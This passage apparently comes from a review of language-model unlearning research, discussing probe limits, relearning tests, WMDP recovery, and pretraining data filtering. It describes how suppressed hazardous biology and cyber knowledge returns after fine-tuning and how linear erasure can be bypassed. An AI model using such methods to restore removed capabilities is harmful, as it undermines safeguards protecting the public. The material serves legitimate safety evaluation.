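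A model might still encode the correct answers but score badly because it doesn't output them, so Li and colleagues also probed it. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on half of the questions to pick the correct option, then tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

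The probe result was weak evidence even about activations. With only 760 questions, half of the 1,520 in biology, and 4,096 numbers in each of Zephyr-7B's activations, a linear probe could easily have missed the right direction. The sample was also too small to pass an equivalence test with a margin of two percentage points above guessing, because even a probe that scored exactly 25% would have had an upper bound of 27.6%. A good chance of passing would require about 2,900 questions. With a five-point margin, a probe scoring up to about 27% would have passed, but the conclusion would still have been wrong.

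The probes also could not have shown that the activations lacked information about the answer, because the prompt determines which option is correct. The last-token activation would almost certainly carry all of that information even in a model that had never read any biology.

### Activations and weights

Whether a model encodes a fact depends mostly on its weights. A probe measures activations, which depend on both the weights and the prompt, so its results cover only what the weights produce on the prompts tested.

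Suppose a late layer stores an answer as a vector v, and adds v to the activation x in proportion to q·x, the component of x along some direction q. Before unlearning, the relevant question produces q·x = 1, so the layer adds v and a probe can read the answer. Unlearning changes an earlier layer so that the question produces q·x = 0. The late layer now adds nothing, so probes at every layer fail to find v. But v is still in the weights, and anything that restores q·x to 1 will bring the answer back.

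Li and colleagues found it was enough for CUT to change the activations of one layer by adjusting the weights of that layer and the two before it. Every later layer keeps its original weights, so CUT could well leave knowledge stored there.

Their appendix reports that further training restored a similar model's performance on the cybersecurity questions. The result is hard to interpret because the appendix describes the training text in one place as material the model was meant to retain and in another as material it was meant to forget. If the text was material it was meant to forget, the model might simply have relearned the answers.

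### Testing for knowledge left in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates recovery from relearning. They first define what removal would mean. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

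I(U(θ);Y) = 0.

In other words, if history had been different and the training data had contained the other year, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. This requires comparing models trained in different possible worlds, whereas I(R;C) compares prompts within one fixed model. A developer has only one of those models.

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing many unrelated facts. They make a model unlearn all of them, train it further on 628 of the questions, and test it on the remaining 157. Since the facts are unrelated, the extra training cannot teach the held-out answers. If the model now gets them right, the answers must have been in its weights.

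Researchers tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with settings that did little damage to other knowledge. On facts learned in pretraining, including a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, the unlearned model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same extra training. This ratio makes recovery look somewhat larger than it is, because guessing already earns some accuracy. If the original model were right 70% of the time, a model that guessed and was right 25% of the time would score 36% on this measure. A score of 88% would mean that the unlearned model had recovered 81% of the original's lead over guessing.

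Deeb and Roger also ran the test on a model that lacked the facts and on one that still held them. The first model had never seen the data, which gave invented people random birth years. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the extra training, so the training taught it little or nothing about the held-out people. In another experiment, they put such facts into the first half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, which guaranteed that the knowledge was still there. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and the extra training raised it to 83%.

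The test can miss hidden knowledge. When a model had learned the birth years in a separate round of fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. Those methods may have removed the facts, but Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test cannot guarantee it. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining the model on some facts might not recover the others.

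An equivalence test would be more useful on accuracy after further training than on a probe's score, because that accuracy is closer to what the absence claim is about. The models that regained 88% would clearly have failed it. With 157 questions in each of two runs, a model that scored 25% would have an upper confidence bound of 29%, so the experiment could show that accuracy was within five points of 25%, but not within two. A pass would still apply only to this way of looking for the knowledge.

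### Later replications

Newer work mostly confirms the result. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that models regained their unlearned WMDP knowledge after training on a small number of related samples. Training on samples from either biology or cybersecurity also brought back knowledge in the other field. Text about one field can hardly teach the facts of the other, so this is good evidence that the knowledge had only been suppressed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to newer methods, which reduced the recovery but did not eliminate it. The reduction held even between models that had seemed to forget equally well.

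*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports measurements that may explain why so much unlearned knowledge comes back. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU multiplied the model's perplexity on the targeted text by about 10,000 and left it unchanged on Wikipedia text. If the perplexity was around 10 beforehand, it rose to roughly 100,000, close to the 128,000 that would result from guessing uniformly among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. A model that only lacked the biology knowledge would still predict the grammar and the common words. RMU seems to have disrupted the model's processing of such text, and further training can repair that.

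A probe can detect knowledge that a behavioural test misses. In a small controlled experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer produced a memorised secret. The secret returned after a single step of training on it, so the behavioural test had given a false null. A probe had scored a perfect 1.000 on the edited model throughout.

Linear erasure has a related problem when others can edit the model. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) concludes from experiments on image classifiers that linear guardedness is a valid guarantee about a fixed representation, but not evidence that an editable model has lost a capability. Its preferred term for such a concept is "guarded" against the attackers tested, rather than "removed".

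### Models that never saw the material

A developer can also keep the knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Models with a safeguard added after training still had the knowledge, even though they scored lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions. Their safeguard quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

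Filtering supports a kind of argument that no probe can. The weights depend on a fact Y only through the training data D, so by the data processing inequality

I(θ;Y) ≤ I(D;Y).

If the data contain no information about Y, the weights contain none either, however the model encodes what it learns. This gives the upper bound that an absence claim needs, without assuming anything about smoothness or probe families.

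Showing that the right-hand side is zero is difficult. The filter passed any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, so it could miss hazardous text that used other words. A filter that caught 99% of a million relevant documents would still leave 10,000 in the training set. A model might also work out some facts from general biology. The argument is therefore exact only for facts that nobody could guess and that the data certainly omit, such as a password generated after training. It would be very hard to apply to deception or test awareness, because a model can learn about lies and exams from almost any large collection of text.

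Models with known training data are also useful as controls. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model that learned this trick could therefore score 21 points above chance and seem to have regained knowledge. Optimised changes to the filtered models' activations were surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores, but not when the models had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned such tricks. The same may be true of some of the recovery that other studies report on WMDP, although tricks are less likely to explain the recovery on Deeb and Roger's questions about the years of historical events.

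Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, measured how probes score when a fact is absent from a model. They used OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, and compared facts from those data with events that happened later. In the 7-billion-parameter model, linear probes scored 80% and 83% on two sets of familiar facts, and 61% and 64% on two sets of later events. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the scores on later events were about 51%, but one rose to 70% when the prompt included five worked examples, almost matching the 71% for one set of familiar facts without examples. No fixed probe score therefore indicates absence, and a team needs a baseline from comparable facts that the model cannot have learned.

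Even a perfect filter on training data does not show what a model can do with information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. A probe would presumably find the answer in their activations too, although it was never in their weights. The safeguard added after training made it harder for models to use the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with access to the abstract. For a model that can search the web, a certificate based on its training data would have to state that it covers only what the model knows without looking anything up.
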